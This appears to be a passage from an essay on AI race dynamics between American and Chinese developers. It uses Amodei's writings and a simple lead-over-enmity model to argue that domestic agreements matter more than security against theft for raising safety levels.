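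In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is some evidence that a leader would hold back, but it comes only from the leader itself. Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's revised safety policy refers to a clear lead, but nobody outside the company decides whether the lead is large enough.

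The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could help with that. They would be outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who check whether a developer follows its stated safety practices. He doesn't propose that they measure leads, but they could confirm how capable a developer's systems are without revealing how it built them. That would be one answer to the question about honest disclosure that readers of the espionage essay left open.

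Better security against China also doesn't widen a company's lead over other American companies. Suppose an American leader is 0.05 ahead of a domestic rival, with enmity of 0.25 between them, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese rival, with enmity of 0.75. Competition with the domestic rival limits the leader's safety level to 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, while competition with the Chinese rival would allow 0.3/0.75 = 0.4. If theft had halved the lead over the Chinese rival and better security restored it to 0.6, the Chinese limit would rise to 0.8. The leader would still choose 0.2 because of the domestic rival. Only an agreement among the American companies, which is the second step of Amodei's plan, would let the leader use its larger lead over China to choose a higher safety level.

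*America First*, a 2026 essay, discusses whether the United States could slow down alone, since the need for a global agreement rests on the fear that China would otherwise take the lead. In the example, slowing down alone would require both the domestic agreement and the secured gap.

China's reaction could offset part of the gain. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would respond if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If the controls raised enmity between the two countries from 0.75 to 1, the Chinese rival in the example would allow a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.8. That is still higher than the 0.4 it allowed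 when half of the gap was leaking, so security would remain worthwhile unless enmity doubled to 1.5. At that level, China would much prefer a disaster to an American victory.
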